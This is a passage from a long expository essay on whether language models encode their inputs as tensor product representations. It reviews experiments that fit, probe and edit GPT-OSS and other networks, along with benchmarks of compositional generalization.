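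This time, vectors from the formula replaced the model's own vectors for the input in every layer, except for text that was the same in every problem. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from the replacements. The most successful roles described an earlier word's position relative to the word whose vector contained it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", both "poet" and "spy" come after "tall", so both vectors can contain it. But "tall" describes only the poet, so its role in the vector for "poet" has to differ from its role in the vector for "spy".

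GPT-OSS did almost as well with these roles as with its own vectors. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. With its own vectors, the model scored 76% on the logic problems, 94% on passives and over 96% on the rest. Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own word did worse, so the vectors apparently combine several filler-role pairs.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a Transformer's graph of links disappears after each layer. At least for these tasks, the vectors encode which words are related and how. McCoy and Smolensky, who helped write the 2022 proposal, have now provided some of the best evidence against that part of it.

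The researchers wrote a parser for each task to assign the roles, so the formula started with a correct analysis of every input. DISCOVER can confirm a structure that someone already suspects, but this version can't find one on its own. The best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks. A formula with that many roles might fit well by storing a separate vector for each pair of word and role, and a network that did the same would not be compositional in any useful sense.

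### Pairs that the formula has never seen

McCoy and colleagues check for this by withholding some filler-role pairs when they fit the formula. For the letter networks, they might leave out every list with C in third place. If the network encodes C the same way in every position, and third place the same way for every letter, the formula can predict the encoding of the missing pair from the other pairs. It can't do this if the network uses an unrelated vector for each pair.

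Even then, a decoder could get some answers right by elimination. Suppose a six-letter list has three letters in withheld positions. The decoder puts the other three letters where they belong, which leaves three letters and three empty places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is 100% for one withheld pair, 50% for two and about 4% for four. Only cases with several withheld pairs are therefore informative.

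In those cases, the formula did far better than guessing for almost all the letter networks and for the full stops in all seven language models. For GPT-OSS, it did so on every task except arithmetic, or five of the six. An arithmetic problem contains only three numbers, so guessing does fairly well, and noise may have hidden a real effect. Or GPT-OSS may encode numbers partly in ways that depend on their position. The test can't separate these explanations, but arithmetic was also the task with the worst ordinary fit.

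The other results are strong evidence that the vectors are built systematically from fillers and roles. But the pairs were new only to the formula. GPT-OSS was trained on ordinary text, which surely includes a word like "scientist" as both subject and object. The experiment therefore shows that the model's encodings of familiar combinations follow a common pattern, but not how it encodes combinations it has never seen.

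### Approximate symbols

On complex sentences, the decoder worked better with the fitted TPRs than with the model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the TPRs and 71% from the model's own vectors, even though it had been trained only on the latter.

McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that each of the model's vectors is roughly a TPR plus a deviation that varies from sentence to sentence. The formula has to use the same vector for "spy" every time, so it can't reproduce these deviations, just as a straight line through scattered points leaves out the scatter. The decoder has learned to rely on the TPR part, so it makes fewer mistakes when it gets that part alone.

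The formula is also applied to the sentence itself, so it restores at full strength any word that the model's vector has almost lost. Some of the extra 25 points may therefore come from information that the model's vector no longer contained. Still, the decoder could use clean TPRs only if the vectors it was trained on had approximately that form.

This is the main reason McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, a view Smolensky proposed in 1988. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think successful networks merely implement symbol systems. Limitivists think networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately.

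The evidence against eliminativism is fairly good, at least for these tasks. Symbolic structure describes what the vectors have in common, and GPT-OSS still works when a formula supplies that structure. The evidence against implementationalism is weaker. McCoy and colleagues note that their fits are close but imperfect, and that editing parts of GPT-OSS's vectors had the predicted effect only about 90% of the time. But a network with exact symbols would also give imperfect fits if the researchers had guessed its roles slightly wrong.

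The decoder result avoids this objection, since wrong roles wouldn't make the formula's vectors easier to read than the originals. But implementationalists can reply that a computer chip's voltages are inexact too, and the chip still runs a program. The decoder did better without the deviations, so in this experiment they acted like noise. The founders need them to be useful, like the t that belongs partly to each word in *petit ami*. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations may help models handle the fuzzier side of language, but they couldn't observe this because all their tasks have exact rules. They also don't say whether the limit involves more training, larger networks or less noise, which makes it hard to derive a prediction.

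### When is a combination new?

Behavioural tests check whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts. In a SCAN-style example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a model learns "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and is then tested on "jump twice and turn left". Researchers can make sure that the last command never occurred in a small network's training data, but they usually can't do this for a large language model.

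The combinations in a test may already have appeared in a model's training data, a problem that Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. The same caution applies to *COGITAO*, which includes tests of leading models on visual transformations. Further training under controlled conditions only partly helps. *OMEGA* (2025) trains models on mathematical skills separately and then tests them on problems that need two skills together, but a model may already have met the two together in its original training data.

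Even a truly new sequence of steps may not require a model to combine anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, study functions on strings of letters. One function keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. Keeping the vowels of "banana" gives "aaa", whose most frequent letter is "a". In the other order, the first step gives "a", and keeping the vowels leaves it unchanged. A network trained on one order will therefore get "banana" right in the other order without having learned how to combine the functions. "Pepper" would distinguish the two orders, because keeping the vowels first gives "e", while finding the most frequent letter first gives "p" and then nothing.

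Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences of such functions. Networks that learned only from final outputs seemed to generalize to new sequences, but their accuracy fell to near zero when the researchers removed every training sequence equivalent to a test sequence. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they agreed on as few as 1% of inputs, so the harder test also removed training sequences that were only loosely related to the test sequences. This probably accounts for some of the fall.

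The effect also appears in larger networks. When Pruthi and colleagues included equivalent sequences in further training of Llama 3-8B, it became significantly better at predicting the output of programs in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A model can therefore score well on unseen programs partly because it was trained on other sequences that compute the same function. Pruthi and colleagues recommend calling a combination new only if its overall function is new.

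### Puzzles with invented rules

Another way to avoid leakage is to invent the rules for each problem and explain them in the prompt. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Compositional-ARC*, with coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid. In one problem, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects that share the grid with a certain neighbour grow to the left. An object with two of these features changes in both ways.

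The model sees twelve examples, six with one feature and six with two. It then has to predict what happens to an object with all three. As a comparison, the researchers also gave models three examples of the full combination. The table shows how often each model got every cell right:

| Model | Shown the full combination | Shown only single changes and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
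| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| 8-billion-parameter model specialized in grid puzzles | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same model, trained further on the examples in the test problems | not tested | 78.20% |
| Transformer with 5.7 million parameters, trained by meta-learning | 99.92% | 78.26% |

The results for o3-mini are the most informative. It could often carry out a triple change after seeing examples of it, so it could read the grids and move objects. But it almost never worked out the triple change from the smaller ones, and in over 30% of its errors it applied only one of the three changes. The task requires more than combination, though, because the model must also discover which feature causes which change.

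The small Transformer had trained on about 83,000 problems of this kind, so its score is a poor basis for comparing it with general-purpose models. The experiment does extend Lake and Baroni's result, which concerned practice at combining words, to spatial problems, since the triples in the test were missing from the model's training. But the model relied heavily on the pairs. Across four versions of the experiment, its average score fell from 86.73% to 21.01% when Mondorf and colleagues removed the pairs from the examples.

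*DecompSR* (2025) uses nonsense words in problems about the relative positions of objects. The prompt pairs stories in nonsense words with the same stories in English, so a model can work out the vocabulary. GPT-4o and o4-mini had some success on problems that needed one step, but their accuracy fell to chance on problems that needed two or more. This drop may overstate the difficulty of combining steps, because a model that has learned the vocabulary imperfectly will also do worse on longer problems.

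All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Scores near 1% were a fair reason to doubt the general-purpose models of that time, but they are a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues avoid the question of what a model has seen by showing it every example in the task. A string of four letters determines a four-by-four grid. Each letter takes one of two values and controls four of the cells. The model receives all 16 possible strings with their grids and has to write a Python program that produces the grids.

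A program that uses the structure needs eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Each rule specifies one letter and four cells, so the program's total size is 8 × 5 = 40. A program that lists all 16 cases specifies four letters and 16 cells for each, so its size is 16 × 20 = 320. Xu and colleagues convert the size into a score from 0 for the list to 100 for the compact program. They count each wrong grid as one more case to list.

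They varied which cells each letter controls:

| Model | A row | A square block | A column | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.69 | 57.07 | 27.31 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.92 | 42.96 | 30.39 | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.67 | 47.57 | 14.71 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.80 | 7.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The four versions are equally compositional, and the compact program is the same size in each. But the models reliably found it only when each letter controlled a row, whose cells are adjacent in the prompt's text. With random cells, o3-mini wrote programs that were almost always correct but had an average size of 318, so it was listing the cases. Even on rows, GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly all 16 grids wrong.

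A test of outputs alone would have given o3-mini nearly full marks in every version. But the score measures whether a model *finds* a hidden structure, and a model that lists the cases might still apply the rule perfectly if given it. Still, the table shows that these models recognized parts much more easily in a familiar layout than in an arbitrary one, which should not happen with a general mechanism for fillers and roles.

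### Knowing both steps and missing the combination

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests models on questions that take two steps to answer, such as the year in which the author of a given book was born. The researchers ask a model for the book's author, then for that author's year of birth, and then for the year of birth given only the book's title. They count how often the model answers the first two questions correctly but gets the third wrong.

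On four representative tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model failed in 72% of such cases and the largest in 39%. Scale helped up to 70 billion parameters, but the model with 405 billion did no better. Models that write out their reasoning before answering failed less often. o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 failed in 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This may be because writing down the author's name turns one hard question into two easy ones, although o4-mini also differs from GPT-4o in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

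Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined the internal vectors of a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its middle layers before the Spanish did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The model was right in both cases, and across tasks its accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared. An intermediate answer might be present in a form that their methods miss, but a second method and direct interventions gave similar results.

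So a correct answer to a two-part question doesn't show that the model computed the parts. The model skipped the parts mostly on tasks where a fixed shift in the vectors leads from the question to the answer. This shortcut works for facts that training has arranged this way, but there is no reason to expect it to work for new ones.

The combining can also happen outside the network. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that current language models still can't reliably solve new problems by composing familiar ones. They study harnesses, which are programs that manage what a language model reads and does. In one harness, a long text stays outside the model, and the model writes code that splits the text and sends the pieces to fresh copies of a language model.

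They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without this harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks in training but improved less on the long ones. The copies were about as accurate on their pieces in the long tasks as in the short ones, so the model had the skills it needed but had difficulty applying them within one huge input. Length and combination both contribute to that difficulty, and for some tasks the code alone produced the solution. The result fits Marcus's case for hybrid systems better than the case for a single network, although a neural network wrote the code.

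### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

If GPT-OSS and similar models build their vectors from fillers and roles, they should handle new combinations well. McCoy and colleagues themselves raise this puzzle, citing an example from the 2020 COGS benchmark. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

They offer a thought experiment about word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. Its vectors were famous for relations such as

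$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

If relations such as king − man + woman = queen held exactly in word2vec, its word vectors would have compositional structure, with one component for royalty and another for gender. But word2vec is a lookup table whose vectors are learned from the contexts in which each word occurs. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary, and the relation would fail for this missing combination of royalty and gender. A model can therefore have compositional vectors without being able to handle new combinations.

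The thought experiment proves that this is possible, but it is a doubtful model of a Transformer. Word2vec shares nothing between the entries for "king" and "queen", whereas a Transformer uses the same weights to encode "hedgehog" as an object that it uses for every other object. Training on other words therefore shapes that encoding, though it may still come out wrong. McCoy and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for future work.

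A network could also fail because of how it processes its encodings, as with the unit that recognized "lock" only on the left. DISCOVER could help tell the two cases apart. Researchers could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit the formula to its other vectors, and give the decoder the vector that the formula predicts for the missing combination. If the decoder produces the correct output, the network's encoding was at fault; if it still fails, the processing is at fault.

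The puzzle may come partly from comparing different things. The encodings that DISCOVER found record which word is in which position of a prompt. Predicting the effect of three invented rules also requires finding and applying those rules, and a record of positions isn't enough for that. GPT-OSS was tested on tasks it already did well, and most of the failures were in other models. The hedgehog example is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Csordás and colleagues greatly improved a Transformer's score on COGS with better training alone. A convincing case would need both compositional encodings and failure on new combinations in the same model, for the same words.

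### What the founders gain and lose

The results on encodings support the founders' theory as a description of neural networks. Smolensky developed TPRs as something a designer could build. He wrote in 1990 that if networks ever learned to represent language by themselves, explaining how would probably require this kind of analysis. Networks of very different designs now seem to have learned such encodings. They can do so without human-written text, since the letter networks learned from random lists, although reversing a list is itself a symbolic task.

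The same results weaken the case for building TPRs into a model. A NECSTransformer binds fillers to roles by design, but ordinary training apparently produces such bindings anyway. The NECSTransformer's advantage would have to be learning these encodings from less data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that learning as much as people do from as little data might require a predisposition toward symbols.

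Because language models fail on new combinations, the planned third generation has more room to improve on them. Its designs are meant to process a filler the same way whatever its role. This uniform processing is the part worth building in if language models already have usable encodings but apply them unevenly. It won't be enough if the encodings themselves go wrong for new combinations, as in the word2vec thought experiment.

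## Does the approach make networks easier to understand and correct?

If ordinary language models encode much of their input as fillers bound to roles, researchers who know the scheme should be able to read a model's vectors and edit them. A separate claim is that networks designed around tensor product representations (TPRs) are easier to read than ordinary ones. Both claims have some support, but the evidence about ordinary networks is now much stronger.

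### Roles that a network learns for itself

A network that builds TPRs computes each filler and each role as a separate vector, so researchers know where to look for them. But the network learns these vectors during training, as the TP-Transformer does, and a role vector might correspond to "subject", to "near the start of the question" or to nothing anyone has a name for.

In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2018) examined such vectors in a network that answers questions about passages of text. For each word, the network selects a filler and a role from learned lists and binds them. The training data contained no grammatical labels, yet some of the learned roles matched grammatical properties, such as being a determiner or a question word.

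The researchers also linked some wrong answers to wrong encodings. When the network selected the wrong filler for the word "Who", a wrong answer was five times more likely. Engineers would like to trace more output errors to one symbol at one word in this way. But this link is a correlation, and an oddly worded question could cause both the wrong filler and the wrong answer. Replacing the wrong filler with the right one and checking the answer again would show whether the filler was the cause.

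Even if the wrong filler caused the error, the value of the diagnosis depends on how often the filler is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filler is wrong in one question out of fifty, and that the network errs on 50% of questions when the filler is wrong and 10% when it is right. Correcting every wrong filler would then remove only about 7% of the errors.

Much of the network also remained uninterpreted. Palangi and colleagues matched particular roles to grammatical categories but did not interpret every filler and role. Ordinary layers used the bindings to find an answer, so even knowing what every role meant would leave most of the computation unexplained. Among the founders' networks, only the Transformer compiled from a symbolic program can be fully explained, and its designers calculated its weights instead of training it.

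### Turning "jump twice" into "jump thrice"

An ordinary network has no separate filler vector to replace. It encodes "jump twice" as one list of numbers, each of which may depend on both words. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to edit such a list, called constituent surgery. They tried it on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the test in which networks translate commands into actions.

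They first fitted a TPR to the network's vectors. Usually the researcher supplies the role scheme for such a fit, but in this study a second network learned the roles. The fitted formula gives a vector for every filler-role pair. To change the command, one subtracts the vector for "twice" in its role and adds the vector for "thrice" in the same role:

$$E' = E(\text{jump twice}) - \text{TPR}(\text{twice}:r) + \text{TPR}(\text{thrice}:r)$$

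The network's own decoder then receives E′. If the edit works, it outputs three jumps instead of two, although the network read "twice".

Small vectors show what happens to the numbers. Let jump = (1, 2), twice = (3, 1) and thrice = (2, 3), with L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1) as the roles of the two words. The edit is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2 & -2\\ 3 & -3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -1\\ 5 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

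and the result is exactly the grid for "jump thrice". All four entries changed, so nobody could have made this edit by finding "the unit for twice" and switching it off.

The result is less exact in a trained network, whose vector for "jump twice" is a TPR plus some deviation that the formula doesn't capture. Surgery replaces "twice" with "thrice" in the TPR but leaves the deviation unchanged, so the decoder still receives the original command's deviation. The edit works only if the decoder produces the correct output despite this deviation.

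Other editing methods derive their edits from the network's responses to other inputs. Activation patching copies internal vectors from a run on a different input, and steering adds a vector, often one averaged over many examples with some desired property. Constituent surgery instead calculates the edit from the formula. This also tests the formula, because one that fit the vectors by accident would produce poor edits.

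McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on their networks for copying, reversing and interleaving letters. They made 1,000 edits for each kind of network and task, and nearly all worked. They also replaced nouns in the vectors that seven language models compute for a full stop. A separately trained decoder reconstructed the altered list or sentence from the edited vectors almost as reliably as it reconstructed the originals.

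### Thirty-one kinds of edit to GPT-OSS

Editing a language model while it performs a task is harder, because information about a single word is spread across many vectors. To make GPT-OSS-20b respond to "The spy helped the poet" as if the spy were an astronaut, McCoy and colleagues subtract "spy" and add "astronaut" in the vectors for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop. They change all five because, according to the fitted formula, "spy" contributes to its own vector and to the vector of everything after it. The role differs in each vector, since it records both the position of "spy" and which word's vector contains it. Across 25 layers, this one change alters at least 125 vectors.

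They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, usually with 100 examples of each. On average the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time. The following are among the edits for which they give details:

| Edit | What it changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that −14 becomes −34 | Filler | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | Filler | 99% |
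| Change how often a function repeats a list | Filler | 100% |
| Call a different function | Filler | 95% |
| Apply the function to a different variable | Filler | 96% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Role | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Role | 89.2% |
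| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Role | 95.8% |

With about 100 trials each, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The ten examples average 96%, well above the overall figure, so the other kinds of edit must have worked less well on average.

Some of these changes, such as moving a relative clause, involve editing several words together. When the task is to put sentences into the present tense, moving the clause can also change a verb from singular to plural. For example, if the clause moves from a singular object to a plural subject, "who recommends" has to become "who recommend". GPT-OSS usually made this adjustment, which suggests that its later processing used the edited structure and did more than copy words into new places.

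McCoy and colleagues also tried a simpler version, editing only the vectors of the words that changed and not the traces in other words' vectors. Edits to fillers worked almost as well, but edits to roles became much less reliable. A word's identity thus seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while information about structure is spread over many. When correcting a model, replacing one item with another is therefore fairly easy, but correcting how items are related requires coordinated changes across the text and a parser that specifies all of them.

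### Structure or word order?

Moving an adjective also changes its position in the word order, so the edits might work by changing the model's record of word position rather than of sentence structure. GPT-OSS adds no position vector to its word vectors, so the edits can't simply be altering that, but training could have produced something similar.

To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

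- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, they moved "popular" to "librarian", shifting it from the fifth word to the eighth. The two edits change word order in the same way but differ structurally, because "librarian" is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the other. If only word order mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence should work on the other.

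Edits applied to the matching kind of sentence worked at least 94% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 worked no more than 7% of the time, so the edits depend on structure. The other four, which all involved relative clauses, worked between 38% and 61% of the time. For those sentences, the formula's "object" and "subject" seem to stand for a mixture of grammatical position and word order. An engineer who relied on these labels would sometimes get unexpected effects.

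### Changing an answer and correcting one

In all these experiments, the researchers made a model behave as if it had received a different input. This is good evidence that the encoded structure influences behaviour, but repairing a mistake is a different task. A user who wants the answer for an astronaut can get it by typing "astronaut" in the input. Surgery would be useful for correction if a model misread its input and someone could replace the encoded structure with the right one.

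The substitution experiments hint at how often that would help. GPT-OSS gets about 24% of the logic problems wrong. When McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for the input with ones computed from the formula, which removed the deviations peculiar to each problem, its accuracy hardly changed. Random noise in the encodings is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. The cause could be a consistent mistake in the encodings, which the fitted formula would reproduce, or it could be how the model uses them. Noise seems to matter more for the separate decoder that reconstructed sentences from the vector for a full stop, which did better with vectors computed from the formula.

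McCoy and colleagues similarly limit their claim to the structure of the encodings, leaving open how the network produces them and how later layers process them. Many errors may arise in that later processing, as with the unit that recognized "lock" only on the left.

### How TPRs predict other methods

Researchers had several methods for reading and editing networks before anyone fitted TPRs to language models. Zhang and McCoy argue that four of these methods (additive analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching) work because the underlying vectors are TPRs.

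Additive analogies are the simplest case. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of digits, and the networks' vectors obeyed relations such as

$$h(2\,1\,7) - h(3\,1\,0) + h(3\,5\,0) \approx h(2\,5\,7)$$

where h is the vector for a sequence. Suppose each vector is a TPR with a linear transformation W and a constant b. Then

$$h(2\,1\,7) = W\big(f_2 \otimes r_{1st} + f_1 \otimes r_{2nd} + f_7 \otimes r_{3rd}\big) + b$$

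$$h(2\,5\,7) = W\big(f_2 \otimes r_{1st} + f_5 \otimes r_{2nd} + f_7 \otimes r_{3rd}\big) + b$$

Subtracting the first line from the second removes b and everything to do with the digits 2 and 7:

$$h(2\,5\,7) - h(2\,1\,7) = W\big((f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_{2nd}\big)$$

The right-hand side doesn't mention the digits that stayed the same. The sequences 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 also differ only by a 5 in place of a 1 in second position, so their difference is identical:

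$$h(3\,5\,0) - h(3\,1\,0) = W\big((f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_{2nd}\big)$$

Setting the two differences equal and rearranging gives the analogy.

The derivation also makes it possible to calculate the difference from the fitted formula and add it to the vector for 2 1 7, without running the network on 3 1 0 or 3 5 0. Analogies calculated this way were at least as accurate as the usual ones, both for digit sequences and for the vectors that larger models compute for sentences.

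A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from a vector using only weighted sums, such as which digit is in second place. Researchers normally train a new probe for every property. Zhang and McCoy build them from a single fitted TPR:

1. Subtract b from the network's vector and undo the transformation W, which gives an approximate grid.
2. Unbind the role of interest, such as second place.
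3. Compare the result with the vector for every possible filler, and choose the filler with the highest score.

In symbols,

$$\text{scores} = F\,\big[W^{+}(h - b)\big]\,u_j$$

where W<sup>+</sup> approximately undoes W, the square brackets arrange the result as a grid, u<sub>j</sub> is the unbinding vector for role j, and F has one row for each filler. Every step is a weighted sum (apart from the constant b), so together they amount to an ordinary linear probe.

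Undoing W is the difficult step. In one case the grid has 4,096 entries and the network's vector has only 256, so W has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse and tune it on examples whose fillers and roles they already know. They give no principled explanation of why it works as well as it does.

The constructed probes nearly matched the trained ones. Both did badly at the same positions in two kinds of recurrent network, even though those networks copied or reversed the digits perfectly. The decoders output almost every sequence correctly from the formula's vectors, so the vectors contained the information, but in a form that a simple weighted sum could not pick out cleanly. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

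Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. They are a popular way to look for concepts inside language models. Under the TPR hypothesis, one can give each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject", its own feature and calculate the weights that detect that pair. Zhang and McCoy did this for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 159 possible features.

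Each feature's score measures how reliably it was more active when its pair was present. For six models, the calculated features scored 95% to nearly 100%, and a common kind of trained autoencoder scored 73% to 98%. That comparison favours the formula, because the trained autoencoders had to discover the features without labels. Autoencoders given the labels scored 97% to nearly 100%. The formula also shows how the features are related, an advantage these scores don't measure. An ordinary autoencoder may list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two separate features, while the formula builds both from one vector for "actor".

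For activation patching, the researchers ran language models on pairs of prompts that differed in one word. One prompt began "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student", and each went on to ask who saw the student. Copying the right vector from one run into the other changes the answer. It also shows where the model holds the information, which was at the subject in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late ones. Zhang and McCoy replaced one of the two runs with a calculation, using the difference

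$$W\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

In all three models, the effects at each layer and position correlated with those of standard patching at 0.999 or higher.

### What the derivations leave open

These derivations prove that the methods should work if a network's vectors are TPRs, but not that the vectors are TPRs if the methods work. A simpler hypothesis makes some of the same predictions. If a network had an unrelated vector for every pair of digit and position, and represented a sequence by adding up the vectors for its pairs, the pairs that two sequences share would still cancel, so the analogy between 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 would still hold. Similarly, a network could have a feature for "actor as subject" that is unrelated to any feature for "actor as object".

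A TPR is distinctive in using the same filler vector in every role. A good fit doesn't by itself show that a network does this, because a formula with enough numbers can store every filler-role pair separately. In Zhang and McCoy's patching experiments, which covered 82 words and three roles, each filler vector had 128 numbers and each role vector had four, enough for the formula to store each pair separately. Tests that withhold some pairs when fitting the formula give better evidence of shared fillers. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory test of this kind, and their formula extended to the withheld pairs, as had happened in the larger tests by McCoy and colleagues.

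*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) also examines sharing. It studies OthelloGPT, a small Transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. The model receives only lists of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier researchers had found that simple probes could read the whole board from the model's vectors, using 192 separate directions, one for each of three states (the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or empty) on each square.

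Lee and colleagues treat squares as roles and the three states as fillers. Their probe converts the model's vector into a grid B and scores each combination as

$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

for square s and state c. It reached 99% accuracy, the same as the separate probes, with only 58% as many adjustable numbers. Perhaps the 192 directions were merely redundant, so that any method of compressing them would have done as well. A standard compression to about the same size reached only 85%, which suggests that dividing the board into squares and states captures something real.

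The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, considerably more than in two control conditions. So these learned roles overlap in a meaningful way, unlike the roles in the tree machines, which are at right angles to one another.

The TPR probes offered no clear advantage over ordinary probes for editing. Lee and colleagues changed the state of one or more squares inside the model and checked whether its predicted moves fitted the altered board. Edits with either kind of probe left almost no errors. The TPR probes were more useful for describing how the directions fit together. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT represents the board as a TPR, only that its directions can be factored that way.

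### How far the methods reach

In most of these studies, the researchers already knew which structure to look for. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a TPR probe requires someone to specify the structure beforehand. That is easy for a board with 64 squares, but nobody has a list of the roles in a conversation about a contract. Researchers can sometimes do without a list, as with the 2020 network that learned its own roles for SCAN. However, SCAN commands use a tiny vocabulary, and the learned roles don't come with names.

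The tests also cover a narrow range of text. Zhang and McCoy's sentences all follow one template, and the tests on GPT-OSS use generated problems with a few fixed forms. Even so, the analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips for one model and six tasks. It also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so outsiders can examine models with published weights, but only the developers could examine the most capable systems this way.

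A less obvious limit is that the formula leaves some variation unexplained. Zhang and McCoy found that it accounted for over 90% of the variation in models that specialize in turning sentences into vectors, but for language models they could guarantee only 60%. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because language models aren't specifically trained to summarize a sentence in its full stop. But every sentence had the form "the ... will ... the ...", so the three missing words determine it completely. If the formula fitted as well as it could, the remaining variation, up to 40%, must reflect how particular words go together rather than extra content. For example, it might reflect whether a chef is likely to see a linguist.

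A sum of separate parts cannot express such interactions. They may have no effect on the tasks the researchers chose, where the formula was nearly sufficient. They could matter much more in ordinary language, and may be part of the graded, holistic processing that the founders think symbolic theories miss. Either way, a large uninterpreted remainder is a problem for anyone who wants to vouch for a model's behaviour.

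### Is there still a reason to build TPRs in?

One expected benefit of giving a network explicit roles and fillers was that it would be easier to understand. That benefit is smaller if researchers can find and edit the same structure in ordinary networks after training. Ordinary networks have also received far more investment, so a tool that works on them is more useful in practice than an easier tool for a kind of network that few people use.

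Explicit roles would still save some work. With a separate vector for each filler and role, researchers would not have to fit a formula or approximately undo a transformation, and the bindings would be exact at the point where the network makes them. However, researchers would still have to interpret the roles, as Palangi and colleagues did. A Transformer with explicit roles also passes information from word to word and layer to layer, so traces of a relation would probably spread through later vectors much as they do in GPT-OSS, and changing the relation would again mean editing many of those vectors.

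Designers could instead use the findings to decide what to build. McCoy and colleagues suggest that if the structure that emerges in training has identifiable flaws, a designer could encourage a version without them, and that if it is robust, a suitable bias might produce it with less training. The uniform processing of fillers that the founders plan for their third generation would help most with correction. An engineer who fixed how such a network handles "lock" on the left would also fix it on the right. In ordinary networks, and in the TPR networks built before 2022, the engineer would have to check each position separately.

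## Can the program be tested?

The claims that make up neurocompositional computing have to be tested separately, because some could be false while others are true. For example, evidence that language models encode sentences as tensor product representations (TPRs) doesn't show that a designer should build TPRs into a network.

### Four claims and what would count against them

The historical claim, made by Smolensky and colleagues, is that compositional structure was a crucial factor in the success of deep learning, alongside computing power and data. If they are right, a network with neither the spatial grid of a convolutional network nor the word-to-word links of a Transformer should do much worse than those designs, even with the same data and computing power. Advocates of scale expect such a network to do about equally well, which would count against the claim, and would blame any remaining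 gap on inefficient use of the hardware. Marcus would give part of the credit to symbolic tools around the networks. The historical claim is the hardest to test, because the Transformer's design also speeds up training. A fair trial would give both networks the same number of calculations, however long they took. Even then, it would show what structure contributes to such networks, which is only indirect evidence of what caused their success.

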